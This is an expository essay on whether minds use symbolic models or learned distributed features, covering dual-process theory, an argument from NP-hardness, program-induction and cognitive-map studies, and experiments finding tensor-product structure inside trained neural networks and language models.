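# Symbolic models, learned features and the two systems of thought: what follows if searching for symbolic models is NP-hard

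## Symbols, learned features and the two kinds of thinking

Cognitive science studies how minds take in, store and use information. One of its longest disputes is over how the mind represents the things a person understands, such as a sentence, a kitchen or a chess position. Some researchers hold that it uses symbolic models, which combine discrete parts according to rules, as sentences and computer programs do. Others hold that it uses patterns of activity across many neurons. Experience shapes these patterns, and no single neuron in them stands for any one thing. These researchers usually express their theories as neural networks, which are computer models made of simple units with adjustable connections.

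An argument from the theory of computation is meant to show that fast thinking must run on learned patterns, and that symbolic search, if it happens at all, has to wait for slow, deliberate reasoning. Its premise is that searching for the right symbolic model is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that does it quickly in every case. Most of the terms in this argument are technical, and a few have two technical meanings.

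### One sentence in two formats

Take the sentence "dogs chase cats". A linguist would draw it as a tree that splits into a subject and a predicate, with the predicate splitting again into a verb and an object. On one line, the tree looks like this:

(sentence (subject dogs) (predicate (verb chase) (object cats)))

This is a symbol structure, a representation that arranges discrete, reusable parts according to rules. Each position in the tree is a role, and the word in it is the filler. Swapping the two nouns makes a different claim from the same parts, "cats chase dogs". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built a famous case against neural networks on this point in 1988. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, it would be odd to meet a person who understood one of the two sentences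 but not the other. Rules can also apply to their own results, so "it's raining" can become "she knows that it's raining" and then "he believes that she knows that it's raining", with no limit on length. The exact arrangement matters too. Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, give the example of (3-2)-1 and 3-(2-1), which have the same symbols in the same order but equal 0 and 2.

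The same sentence can be represented as numbers, with (2, 1, 0) for "dogs", (0, 3, 1) for "chase" and (2, 0, 1) for "cats". These values are invented, and a real network has hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word, which are set by training. No position in the list means "dog". The first number is high for dogs and cats, and it might be high for horses too. This is a distributed representation, in which each pattern is spread over many positions, or units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. "Learned features" refers to the same thing but emphasizes that learning, rather than a designer, determines what each unit responds to.

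Adding the three lists gives (4, 4, 2), but "cats chase dogs" gives the same total, so the total doesn't show who chases whom. Networks have ways around this, the crudest of which is to use one list for dogs as subject and another for dogs as object.

Numbers have the advantage that they can vary gradually. Browning and LeCun describe a network that learns to recognise chairs without anyone having to define a chair. Images of chairs end up close together in the network's space of numbers, and it classes a new object by how near it lies to that cluster. Because a small change to the numbers makes a small change to the output, training can also improve the network through many tiny adjustments, each in a direction that reduces the error. Trees can't be adjusted this way, because nothing lies halfway between "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase rats". A learner that works with symbol structures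 has to jump from one candidate to another and check whether the new one fits better. Much of the argument depends on this difference.

### World models

The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a modern version. People acting in the world never see its full state, so they need an internal model that includes a belief about the hidden state, an account of how that state produces what they sense, and an account of what would change if they acted. For example, when a driver sees brake lights come on two cars ahead, the red light is the observation, and the hidden state is that something up the road has made the other driver brake. The driver can then work out what will follow from braking now or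 a second later.

The definition of a world model doesn't mention symbols. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) includes among its examples the place cells and grid cells of rats, neurons whose activity corresponds to the animal's location and which it needs to find its way. So both a rat's neurons and a set of equations can be a world model. The dispute is about whether any of people's world models are symbolic, and almost nobody in it denies that people have world models of some kind.

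### What problem, what procedure, what hardware

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes how the physical system carries out the procedure. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with Marr's example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

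The levels matter because the same behaviour can support a claim at one level without settling a claim at another. Suppose a speaker's judgments about which sentences are grammatical agree almost perfectly with a formal grammar. The grammar is then a good description of the problem the speaker solves. The speaker's head may contain the grammar's rules, or it may contain a network that approximates them without containing any rules. Griffiths and colleagues favour the second reading. They use symbolic systems at the computational level, to describe the problems that minds face, and look to neural networks for an increasingly complete account of the procedure.

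The argument from NP-hardness crosses between these levels. Hardness is a property of a problem, so it belongs to the computational level, while the conclusion that fast thinking runs on learned features is about procedures and representations. Hardware matters little to the argument, because neurons a thousand times faster would speed up every search by the same factor, but search time would still explode as the problem grew.

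### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists have long distinguished quick, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful thinking, under many names. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous in 2011. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) collected such pairs of terms from Kant onwards, used a language model to measure how similar their definitions are, and concluded that the pairs describe much the same distinction.

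Despite the similar wording, there is disagreement about what makes a process belong to one system or the other. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish the features that define the two kinds of processing from those that usually accompany them.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; makes minimal demands on working memory | Occupies working memory; allows "cognitive decoupling" |
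| Typical, but not required | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based |

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates a few items at a time, such as the digit to carry in a sum. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, as reading does when a literate adult glances at a word. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, which is necessary for asking "what if?". Evans and Stanovich have replaced the labels System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because "System 1" sounds like a single thing when it covers emotional reactions, inborn modules, conditioned associations and skills that practice has made automatic. The older labels are still more common and do little harm if the reader understands that "System 1" covers many processes.

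Researchers can test for the defining feature by occupying working memory with something else. In a 1983 study, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed necessarily from their premises. Across three experiments, 71% accepted the argument that because no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted the argument that because no millionaires are hard workers and some rich people are hard workers, some millionaires are not rich people. The two arguments have the same form and neither is valid, but the first has a believable conclusion. When later experimenters imposed a time limit or gave people a second task that occupied working memory, logical accuracy fell and belief influenced the answers more. Evans and Stanovich propose that automatic processing produces a default answer, which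 deliberate reasoning replaces only if the person has the capacity and the inclination to step in. Critics doubt that this takes two kinds of process.

The argument about NP-hardness relies on two words in the lower row of the table, "fast" and "associative". Speed is the less reliable of the two. Sun, in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, reports that implicit processes are generally faster than explicit ones in exercising skills, but generally not in handling declarative knowledge, the kind that people can state. Steven Sloman made format the dividing line in 1996. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises one of his systems as associative, working by similarity and closeness in time, and the other as applying rules to symbolic, language-like representations. Sloman's definition makes it nearly true by stipulation that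 fast thinking is not symbolic, so the argument has something to prove only under the definition of Evans and Stanovich, where this is an empirical claim that could turn out to be wrong.

Deliberate reasoning also needs a finer description. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* separates four functions: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one and regulating the process. Symbolic search would be a way of generating responses. A person who spends ten minutes finding reasons for a snap judgment is deliberating, but may not be searching for a new answer.

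### Search while learning and search while using

Symbolic search means looking through many possible symbol structures for one that fits the data or reaches a goal. It can happen on two different occasions.

The first occasion is learning. A child hears many sentences and ends up with one grammar out of all the possible candidates. The number of candidates grows quickly with their size. Ten symbols make 100,000 strings of length five and a hundred billion billion of length twenty, and although most of those are nonsense, something has to rule them out. The second occasion is use, as when an adult who already has the grammar has to find the parse tree of a new sentence, or a chess player who knows the rules looks for a good move.

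Finding a model can take much more work than using it, or much less. The rules of chess fit on a page, but choosing a move can take an hour. Kepler worked for years on observations of Mars before he settled on an ellipse for its orbit. A student who has the formula can calculate the planet's position in minutes. Neural networks are typically like the Mars example. Training takes an enormous number of small adjustments, but afterwards an answer takes one pass through the connections. If a thousand units feed another thousand, that step takes about a million multiplications, whatever the input.

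Doing the work in advance like this is called amortisation. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes it as learning System 1 shortcuts that approximate what slower, deliberate reasoning would have produced. *Dual Process Theory* (Bellini-Leite, 2022) uses the everyday example of learning to drive. A novice has to think about the gears, pedals and wheel, and may miss an animal crossing the road. An experienced driver does most of the handling automatically and notices the animal as something unexpected.

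The difficulty of learning a model and the difficulty of using one do not correspond to the two systems of thought. Children acquire the grammar of their first language over several years without deliberating about it, so their search for a grammar, if it is a search, is neither quick intuition nor conscious reasoning. Proving that a certain kind of model is hard to learn also does not prove that it is hard to use, or vice versa.

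### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People have symbolic models of the world, at least in part.
2. Searching for such models is NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
3. A brain cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly in general. It may do well on many particular cases.
4. So fast thinking runs on learned features.
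5. Symbolic search, if there is any, belongs to deliberate reasoning.

Step 1 is a claim about people, and it leaves open where symbols come from. Browning and LeCun describe a nativist tradition, which holds that the capacity to manipulate symbols is inborn and that words and numerals derive from it. They also describe an empiricist tradition, which holds that symbols are cultural inventions for communication and that the inner monologue derives from their public use. Either side could accept step 1. Step 2 is a mathematical claim, and whether it is true depends on which search is meant. Step 3 connects the mathematics to the brain.

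The steps appear separately in the literature. *Research Agenda*, a forum proposal about building world models for AI, makes claims similar to the first two: that a human's world model is symbolically interpretable by the mind that contains it, and that learning by symbolic methods works badly because the space of candidate representations is hard to traverse. Steps 4 and 5 resemble a position Sun took in a 1994 book, that explicit processes use symbolic representations and implicit processes use subsymbolic (distributed) ones.

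Bellini-Leite develops the same division in the most detail, without relying on NP-hardness. On this account, System 1 constantly predicts the brain's next input, corrects itself using the errors, and stores what it has learned as probabilities spread over many connections. System 2 works like the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. System 2 starts with one expression for the problem and another for a solution proposed by System 1, then applies rules one at a time to reduce the difference between them. Bellini-Leite expects System 2 to be slow partly because the brain is a network of cells, which is poorly suited to simulating a step-by-step machine. If step 2 is right, System 2 is also slow because the problem itself is hard, and better hardware would not remove that difficulty.

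## The case that people think with symbolic models

### Thought as search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon meant the General Problem Solver to be a theory of how people think as well as a working program. They gave people puzzles, asked them to talk aloud while solving them, and compared the transcripts with the steps of a program. One puzzle was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. That leaves nine letters for nine digits, or 362,880 possible assignments. Nobody goes through them in order. A good solver cuts them down like this:

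- In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 is 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
- In the next column, L + L + 1 ends in R. Twice L is even, so R is odd.
- In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again. Either E is 0, or E is 9 and a 1 has carried over. T has already taken 0, so E is 9.
- In the left-hand column, 5 plus G, perhaps with a carried 1, gives R. So R is more than 5. It is odd, and E has taken 9, so R is 7.

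Each state of the puzzle is a symbol structure, the sum with some of its letters replaced by digits. Each deduction turns one structure into another, and a solver who guesses wrongly goes back to an earlier one. In 1976 Newell and Simon generalized this account into two hypotheses. According to their physical symbol system hypothesis, a system that stores and manipulates symbol structures "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". According to their heuristic search hypothesis, such a system solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them until one is a solution. Heuristics are rules of thumb that shorten the search, such as starting with the column that has the most known digits.

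The word "necessary" makes this a very strong claim, because it implies that anything with general intelligence, including a brain, must be a symbol system at some level. The transcripts aren't enough evidence for that. They record deliberate work on puzzles already stated in symbols, and people talking aloud will produce sentences whatever the underlying process is. But Newell and Simon recognized the difficulty that the argument from NP-hardness depends on. They wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, so on their view a good thinker needs to search very little.

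### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argue that people use symbols in all thought, not only in solving puzzles. One of their arguments starts from productivity. People understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, and, as with the nested sentences about rain, there is no longest thought. A finite brain can have unlimited thoughts only if it builds them from a limited stock of parts, using rules that apply to their own results.

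This argument depends on setting aside limits of memory, attention and lifespan. A critic who keeps those limits can reply that people have a huge but finite number of thoughts, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, which would hold even for a mind with few thoughts.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
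2. This holds for thoughts in general and for everyone, so it is no coincidence, and a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. If thoughts are symbol structures, the explanation is easy. Both thoughts have the same parts and need the same rule for combining them, so a person equipped for one is equipped for the other.
4. Being a neural network does not connect the two thoughts. An engineer could build a network with a unit for "John loves the girl" and nothing for the reverse.
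5. So either a network contains symbol structures, in which case it is only the hardware of a symbolic mind, or it leaves systematicity unexplained.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrasebook. A tourist can memorise how to ask for the station without being able to ask for anything else, but native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about inference: it would be strange to meet someone who could infer that John went to the shop from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went", but not from "John, Mary and Susan went".

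One classic objection to the first two steps is that people are less systematic than those steps imply. English speakers understand "the rat the cat chased died", but most give up on "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", which applies the same rule once more. Content also interferes with inference. Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid arguments far more often when the conclusions were believable.

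Defenders of symbols answer that these are failures of performance. The speaker knows the rule but runs out of memory while applying it, or lets a belief interfere. With pencil, paper and a minute, most people can work out that the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the rat, and the rat died. This is a fair answer, but it limits what the evidence shows. In these cases people become systematic when they have time and a place to write things down, so the evidence for symbolic rules is evidence about deliberate reasoning.

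The other classic reply is an objection to step 4. Around 1990, Paul Smolensky showed how a network can multiply the pattern for a role by the pattern for its filler, so that one distributed representation records who loves whom. Around the same time, David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by working directly on compressed patterns, without unpacking them into trees. The network could then convert sentences that were not in its training data. Fodor's side replied that showing a network can be systematic isn't enough, because the theory has to explain why minds always are.

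The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that symbolic theories don't meet this standard either. A grammar can have a rule that lets "John" be a subject and "the girl" an object without having a rule for the reverse. Such a grammar is symbolic but not systematic. To explain systematicity, the symbolic theory must add that people acquire general rules, just as the network theory must add that training leads to general ways of combining patterns. The comparison is therefore between two theories of learning. Large language models can swap subjects and objects in this way without anyone building trees into them, which makes the network theory much stronger than it was in 1988. Symbol structures remain a good explanation of systematicity, but we can no longer assume they are the only one.

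### Symbol structures in perception

More recent defenders rely less on what thought must be like and more on experiments. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, survey work on adults, infants and animals in support of a language of thought, Fodor's name for a symbolic format in the mind. They identify it by six properties, and "dogs chase cats" illustrates most of them:

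- **Discrete constituents:** the thought has separate parts, and one can change while the others stay the same.
- **Role-filler independence:** "dogs" is the same item whether it fills the role of chaser or of chased.
- **Predicate–argument structure:** "chase" applies to two things, in a fixed order.
- **Logical operators:** the thought can combine with "not", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** it can serve as a premise in reasoning about almost anything.
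- **Abstract content:** it can be about animals in general, with no particular look or sound.

A picture or a simple association could have one or two of these properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six repeatedly turn up together in unrelated fields of research, which would be surprising if nothing in the mind had a sentence-like format.

Their evidence includes the compositional features of object perception. The main example is the object file, a temporary record that the visual system keeps of each thing it is following. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs reported a way to detect these records. Two boxes appear on a screen, and a letter flashes in each. The empty boxes then move, a letter appears in one of them, and the viewer names it as fast as possible. Viewers are quicker if the letter appeared earlier in that same box than if it appeared in the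 other one. Both letters are equally familiar, so the advantage must come from a record that links the letter to its box and moves with the box.

Robert Gordon and David Irwin then changed what appeared the second time. The advantage survived when a word came back in capitals instead of small letters, and also when a picture of the thing replaced the word. A stored image of the original display could not produce the advantage with pictures, because the word "fish" looks nothing like a fish. The file seems to hold something closer to a note that this object is "fish". Other experiments test whether the parts of a record are separate. Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez asked people to remember several coloured shapes at different angles and then report both the colour and the angle of one of them. People often forgot one and remembered the other, whereas the two should tend to disappear together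 if memory stored each object as a single snapshot.

Infants may reason with logical operators before they can speak in sentences. In 2018, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed 12- and 19-month-olds two toys whose top halves looked the same. A screen hid the toys, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top showed and the infants could not know which it was. Then one toy came into view outside the cup, so the cup had to contain the other. The infants' pupils widened at this point, and they looked longer, as they do at surprising events, when the cup turned out to hold the wrong toy. This looks like "A or B; not A; so B". But an infant could get the same result by keeping a single guess about the cup and replacing it when it proved wrong, without ever having a thought that contains "or".

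The object-file experiments are good evidence that the visual system keeps objects separate from their properties and the properties separate from each other. They are weaker evidence about how neurons do this, since a network that binds roles to fillers, as Smolensky's does, could also separate the box from the letter. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind may contain many formats, including ones that resemble deep neural networks.

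Object files also complicate the argument from NP-hardness. They work quickly, and people don't have to deliberate to open one. If they are symbol structures, then fast thinking doesn't run only on learned features. The argument can still hold if it is limited to search. Writing "fish" into a file takes little computation, because the viewer doesn't have to choose among billions of possible files. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues go further and count automatic, intuitive judgments in adults, including logical ones, as evidence for their view.

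### Learning a rule as writing a program

If object files are symbol structures, they show that people use such structures. Research on program induction studies how people find new ones. Its basic idea is that learning a concept is like writing a short program that reproduces the examples. Suppose someone sees a machine turn one list of numbers into another and has to work out what the machine does. In the first example, [4, 9, 1, 7] becomes [9, 7]. Many rules fit this example. The table lists four of them and what each would produce for two more lists.

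| Rule | [4, 9, 1, 7] | [8, 3, 6] | [2, 5, 1, 6, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every second number | [9, 7] | [3] | [5, 6] |
| Keep the two largest | [9, 7] | [8, 6] | [6, 9] |
| Keep numbers over 5 | [9, 7] | [8, 6] | [6, 9] |
| Keep numbers over 4 | [9, 7] | [8, 6] | [5, 6, 9] |
| What the machine does | [9, 7] | [8, 6] | [5, 6, 9] |

The second example eliminates the first rule and the third example eliminates two more, so three examples are enough to choose among these four rules, but not among all possible rules. For example, "Keep numbers over 4, but reverse the list if it has more than forty numbers" also fits everything in the table.

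Program-induction models deal with this by giving shorter programs more weight. In a simple version, a rule gets a weight of zero if it fails to reproduce the examples and 2^(−n) if it reproduces them, where n is the number of symbols in its program. If "keep numbers over 4" takes three symbols, its weight is 1/8. If the version with the forty-number exception takes ten, its weight is 1/1,024, making it 128 times less probable. This applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand by how well it predicts the data. This weighting explains how a learner can be fairly confident after three examples, while a network that starts from nothing might need thousands.

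The short program is hard to find because, as with grammars, the number of candidates grows very quickly with length. Many models of this kind do well on simple rules but get rapidly worse on longer rules, while people learn some fairly long rules without much trouble.

Joshua Rule and colleagues proposed a solution in 2024. Their model searches through metaprograms, programs that revise other programs. Suppose a machine turns [2, 4] into [7, 2, 4] and [5, 1, 3] into [7, 5, 1, 3]. The model can start by memorising both pairs, which gives a correct but useless program. It can then apply a revision that means roughly "keep what the cases share and put a variable where they differ", which produces "7, followed by the input". The model reaches the rule in two steps and doesn't have to assemble it blindly from its parts, because the examples supply most of the structure.

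Rule and colleagues compared people with several learning models on 100 list rules. People and models were given an input, predicted the output and were then shown the right answer. The metaprogram model matched human learning more closely than the other models did, and it needed orders of magnitude less search. The computation it needed to reach the median person's performance was within conservative estimates of how much computation people could do in the time.

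That last result is relevant to the argument from NP-hardness because it suggests that symbolic search can be feasible for the kinds of rules people do learn. It doesn't show that such search is feasible for every rule, and the median person failed to learn many of the rules tested. The task also gives people discrete symbols and time to think, so it is close to the best case for the symbolic view. The comparison with neural networks is also out of date. It included Codex, an early language model for writing code, and today's models are far better at this kind of problem.

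Spatial knowledge is a harder test, because a place doesn't come as a list of symbols. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people store places as programs where they can. For a building with four identical rooms of 25 squares each, a direct map has to store 100 squares, while a program can store one room and an instruction to repeat it four times. Planning also takes less computation, because a good way of searching one room will work for the others. The whole route may be a little longer than the best possible one, which makes the theory testable.

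Kryven and colleagues had 30 people navigate structured mazes and analysed their routes in 20 of the mazes. People planned in modules, as the program account predicts. A model that infers a likely program for the map and plans with it predicted their behaviour better than planners that treat the map as unstructured, even when those planners had human-like limits. It also needed much less memory. *Planning with Generative Cognitive Maps* develops the same idea into a model called GenPlan, which saves computation by reusing its plan for a part of the map wherever that part recurs.

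Thirty people is a small sample, and planning room by room doesn't prove that people have programs in their heads. A network trained on many buildings could learn to plan the same way. The model also isn't purely symbolic, since its expectations about likely maps come from a large language model. *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models* tests the hypothesis that people combine the two formats. In its model, a language model retrieves relevant background knowledge and writes a small probabilistic program for the situation at hand, and the program then does the reasoning. The paper tries this on short stories about sporting contests. In both models the symbolic part is small and temporary, and learned features guide much of the search for it. This theory is more modest than Newell and Simon's, and easier to reconcile with how quickly people react to new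 situations.

### Having a model and being able to read it

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of goal-directed systems, makes a simpler argument for step 1, based on what people can notice about their own thinking. In *Research Agenda*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, Ruthenis calls human world models "autosymbolic", meaning that the mind containing such a model can read it as a symbolic structure. The evidence is that people understand economies and living bodies even though working memory holds very little. They do this by chunking. A biologist understands an organ in terms of tissues and a tissue in terms of cells, and each step is small enough to hold in mind. Chunking also works downwards. To guess how a geopolitical crisis will affect a friend's job, one can go from the economy to the friend's company to the friend's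 position, ignoring every other company.

A commenter called this "very false" and offered three kinds of counterexample. Physical skills such as riding a bike or touch typing don't transfer easily to the other hand or foot, though they should if people could read the rules they use. Everyone sees well, but painting still takes years to learn. And people who speak grammatically usually need a teacher to tell them what the grammar is. The commenter allowed that some people's more abstract models might be roughly symbolic to them.

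Ruthenis replied that every concept is an example. "Cats", "trees" and "grammar" are variables that a person can retrieve, understand and use to solve new problems. People have to reverse-engineer their instincts and can't break most concepts down into basic mathematical operations, but their conscious knowledge includes all of science and technology. Science didn't persuade the commenter, because it is a collective effort and can only accumulate steps that scientists can explain to each other. Individual steps inside one scientist's head may be quite opaque, as with "research taste", the sense of which problem is worth working on.

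The claim that people can report a model is different from the claim that a model produces their predictions and actions, since a system can run a symbolic program that it can't read. In the commenter's examples, people fail to report a model. Learned features are a natural explanation for cycling, but they fit grammar less well. The linguists who most firmly believe in a mental grammar think it is symbolic and unconscious, so they would expect people to be unable to state its rules.

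Ruthenis's examples show more than an ability to report thoughts, but they don't show that people have a fully symbolic model. In an example Ruthenis uses elsewhere in the discussion, someone who has never thought of a triangular lightbulb can put the idea together on request. This is productivity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, and it suggests that "triangular" and "lightbulb" are separate, reusable parts. It doesn't show what is inside those parts, since a person can retrieve "cat" as a unit and reason with it without having any rule for recognising cats. *Research Agenda* allows for this in a footnote, which says that human world models may be only "symbolic enough", with some parts accessible to intuition alone.

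People can also report the wrong model of their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. The models they reported were sensible, but weren't the ones they had used to choose.

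This is why people's predictions are better evidence than their reports. A person who thinks the list machine keeps the two largest numbers will answer [6, 9] to the third list in the table, and a person who thinks it keeps numbers over 4 will answer [5, 6, 9], whatever either of them says afterwards. But a network that has learned to approximate a rule would give the same answers as the rule, and Griffiths and colleagues prefer this explanation of such results. The strongest evidence that people think with symbolic models comes from cases like the student with Kepler's formula, who has the symbols on paper and changes the answer by changing a symbol.

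## How learned features can carry structure, in networks and in brains

A rule and a network that approximates it can give the same answers, so researchers learn more from how a system stores structure than from its answers alone. They can study this thoroughly in artificial networks, where they can inspect every weight and activation, but much less thoroughly in brains.

Learned features can be symbolic, though the argument from NP-hardness makes the two sound incompatible. A pattern spread over many units can represent a symbol structure, and some networks seem to learn such patterns through ordinary training.

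### The binding problem

Adding up the lists of numbers used earlier gives the same total for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", because a sum records only which pieces are present. A network also has to tie each piece of information to its place, and cognitive scientists call this general difficulty the binding problem. It also arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with a red square beside a blue circle, which a viewer must not confuse with a blue square beside a red circle.

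The crude solution is to keep separate lists for dogs as subject and dogs as object. With 30,000 nouns and twenty positions, that would take 600,000 lists. The lists would also be unconnected, so a learner that had met "walrus" only as the subject of sentences would have no list for it as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that speakers' knowledge of their language is not like a phrasebook in this way.

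Smolensky's solution keeps one list for each word and one for each role, and multiplies them. It is easy to do by hand with lists of two numbers. The values here are invented:

- dogs = (2, 1) and cats = (1, 3)
- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1)

The tensor product of a word and a role is a table made by multiplying each number in the word's list by each number in the role's list. For dogs as subject, the top row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 1, and the bottom row is 1 × 1 and 1 × 1. Adding the table for cats as object gives the code for the sentence, leaving out the verb for now.

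| | dogs as subject | cats as object | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |

The same procedure for "cats chase dogs" gives 3, −1 in the top row and 4, 2 in the bottom row, so the two sentences now have different codes.

Reading a word back out is called unbinding. To find the subject, multiply each row by the subject role's numbers, add the products, and divide by 2, the sum of the squares of the role's numbers. For "dogs chase cats", the top row gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or dogs. The object role's numbers give (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, or cats. This works because the two roles are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0), so the word in one role cancels out when you read out the other.

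The verb needs a third role, but two numbers allow only two independent roles. Suppose the verb role is (1, 0) and "chase" is (0, 2). The code becomes 3, 1 and 6, −2. Unbinding the subject now gives (2, 2), which is still closer to dogs than to any other word, and unbinding the object gives (1, 4), which is still closest to cats. But unbinding the verb gives (3, 6), which is closer to cats than to chase. Retrieval becomes unreliable as more roles share the same space. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unbinding can stay accurate there even when the roles overlap somewhat.

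Written as a list, the code for the sentence without its verb is (3, 1, 4, −2). Each number depends on both animals, so no single position means "dogs" and the representation is distributed. It also has the separate, reusable parts of a symbol structure, since the same (2, 1) goes into the code whether the dogs chase or flee. A word in the subject role produces a table with two equal columns, and a word in the object role produces columns with opposite signs. In the four-dimensional space of such tables, subjects therefore lie in one plane and objects in another at right angles to it.

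A trained network is unlikely to show this arrangement so neatly. It may stretch, rotate and shift the whole space, which gives the general formula W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b. Here f ⊗ r is the tensor product of a filler and its role, Σ sums the pairs, W stretches and rotates the space, and b shifts it. The resulting numbers look like noise to a person, but the arrangement is still there and later parts of the network can easily undo the change.

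### Finding the structure in trained networks

Smolensky described how to build such a network. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which Smolensky co-wrote, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary networks develop tensor products that nobody built in. Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow on a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder compresses the letters into a single vector (a list of numbers), and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone.

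1. Train the network in the usual way. Ten copies all scored 100% on lists they had not met in training.
2. Guess what the fillers and roles are. The fillers are the letters. The role might be a letter's position counted from the left, from the right or from both ends, or it might be the pair of letters on either side. As a control, every letter can have the same role, which amounts to having no structure.
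3. Fit the tensor product formula. A computer adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. Throw away the encoder, feed the formula's output to the original decoder, and count how often the decoder gets the entire list right.

The decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies when it used positions counted from both ends. It did nearly as well with positions counted from the right, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. It did badly with positions counted from the left, and so did the version without structure.

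Those poor results are reassuring, because a good fit would mean little if the formula could fit anything. The neighbouring-letters scheme did worse in every test than the scheme that counts from both ends, even though it has 729 possible roles and the other has 21, so the formula doesn't succeed just by having more numbers to adjust. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, the formula without structure worked well. Across four kinds of network and three tasks (copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends), the lowest average accuracy was 97.3%, and all the others were above 99%.

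Language models are harder to study because they have a vector for every word and punctuation mark at every layer, rather than one vector per sentence. McCoy and colleagues looked first at the vector for the full stop, by which point the model has taken in the whole sentence. They tested seven models with public weights: GPT-2-XL, Pythia, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. They chose versions that fit on one graphics processor, which are small by current standards. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, did so perfectly for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", even when the vector came from the formula instead of the language model.

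This shows that the structure is in the vectors, but the model itself might never use it. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, sums, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. They then replaced the model's vectors for the input at all 25 layers with vectors built from the formula, using roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object". GPT-OSS did almost as well with these substitutes. The largest drop was about 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

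### Moving an adjective

If the formula is right, a small change to it should produce a predictable change in the model's answer. In the hand-worked example, one could subtract the table for cats as object and add the table for another animal as object. McCoy and colleagues kept the word and changed its role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the code for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each.

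| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

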